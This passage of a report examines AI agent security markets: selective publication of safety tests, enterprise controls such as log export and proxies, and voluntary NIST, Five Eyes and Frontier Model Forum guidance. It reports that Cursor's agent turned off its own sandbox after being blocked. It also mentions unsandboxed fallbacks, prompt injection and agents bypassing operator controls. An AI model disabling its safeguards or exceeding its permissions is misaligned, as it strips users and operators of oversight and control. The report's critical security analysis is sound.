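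Makers can also choose what to publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, nine of the 30 agents had published capability scores, often without any safety results. The index calls this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes high-level safety principles but only some of the evidence needed to judge the risk.

Makers can also mislead buyers by choosing which safety test results to publish. Suppose two products are equally secure and each test is equally likely to favour either one. A maker that runs four independent tests has a 94% chance of winning at least one, and it can publish only the ones it wins. The published figures would be accurate, but they would wrongly suggest that its product is more secure.

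Anderson saw a related problem in the security certificates of the 1990s. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated products that it intended to use. A later European scheme had vendors pay for the evaluation, and the international standard that followed, the Common Criteria, kept this arrangement. This gave vendors a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson worked on half a dozen disputed cases and found none of the results satisfactory.

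Agent makers are also paying for tests of their own products. Keeping the attack scenarios secret, as Trajectory Labs did, prevents a maker from preparing for them, but the maker can still choose not to publish an unwelcome result. A public commitment to publish the result, made before testing starts, would prevent that.

Competing on test scores gives companies a reason to improve security only in the areas the tests cover. Checking that permission prompts name the right file wouldn't raise a company's injection score, and GhostApproval wouldn't have affected any maker's score.

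### What business customers have obtained

Large customers can question a maker and refuse to buy, so they don't have to rely on published scores. When companies were evaluating Cowork, their security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators export activity logs, one of the clearest cases of buyers' concerns shaping an agent product's security features. Administrators can also restrict which folders users can share with the agent.

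Anthropic also waited about six weeks longer to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers than for individual and Team subscribers, so that administrators, who could object, had time to review the change. OpenAI was competing for both groups, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference.

Some companies add their own protections. Vorwerck reports that Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. The payroll company Gusto sends its agents' tool traffic through a proxy that inspects it and limits what the agents can do. An engineer at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and the company monitors its agents' behavior. Even among these enthusiastic customers, one Gusto engineer still checks every action by hand when working on production systems.

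Individual users mostly get whatever the maker chooses. After Cowork moved to the cloud, for example, only business customers could still choose to run new tasks locally.

However, business buyers haven't made the market more transparent for everyone else. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, products for automating business work had the most empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Companies may get this information privately before they sign a contract, in which case smaller buyers don't benefit.

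Some buyers may also settle for a certificate. The index found that business platforms mostly present safety as compliance with general data security standards. HubSpot, for example, reports that a testing company tried to break into its agent product, but doesn't publish the method or results. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from well-known suppliers to avoid blame if something goes wrong. A certificate can also protect them from blame, whether or not it covers prompt injection.

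### Guidance from industry and governments

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief, the guidance from national security agencies and NIST's work on agents are all voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but so far it mainly requires makers to report attacks and severe incidents. Voluntary guidance could still affect competition by giving buyers a common list of questions to ask.

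The Frontier Model Forum describes its brief as a preliminary overview. It recommends restricting what agents can reach rather than relying on detection alone, but each time it weighs security against usability and lets whoever deploys the agent decide the balance. It also warns that approvals users click through may create only the illusion of oversight. Many of its examples are practices its members already had, such as OpenAI's check on web addresses, which dates from January. The brief therefore can't have caused the changes it describes, though it may help smaller companies catch up.

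Governments have been more cautious. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards mature, organizations should prioritize containing risk over efficiency, according to a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

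Some current products already match parts of this advice. For instance, the agencies recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and Anthropic's auto mode does something similar. But Anthropic previewed auto mode in March, before the agencies published their guidance, so the guidance can't have prompted it.

Other products still fall short of the guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, which recommends defaults that fail safely, so that an agent stops and asks a person when something is uncertain. Five months after the guidance came out, Claude Code still ran commands without a sandbox by default if the sandbox couldn't start. The agencies also want makers to prevent agents from changing their own privileges. In the EMBRACE tests published in October, Cursor's agent turned off its own sandbox after the sandbox blocked a command.

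NIST is working on the narrower problem of identity, which includes how to tell an agent from its user and how to give it only the access it needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for comments on a possible project. Their questions show that the work was at an early stage. For example, they asked how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

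The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles based partly on them. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that each agent should have its own identity, have minimal, temporary and easily revoked access, and leave a record it can't alter. These principles would limit the damage from a hijacked agent whichever model it used. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. The NIST centre running the project, NCCoE, is still collecting comments and will end the project with a practice guide, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

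NIST's other work on agents is also voluntary. In February it announced an initiative to promote industry-led standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. In October, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten practices for handling agents that bypass their operators' controls. The practices cover incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so they apply mostly before a product reaches users.

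Public attention alone has had limited success in getting makers to disclose more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and just four of the 30 agents received substantive comments. The Index concludes that voluntary reporting may not be enough and that governments may need to require it. Without a new law, a large buyer could still get some makers to disclose more by refusing to buy any agent whose maker doesn't publish its test results. Makers would then have a commercial reason to publish them, and smaller customers could read them too.
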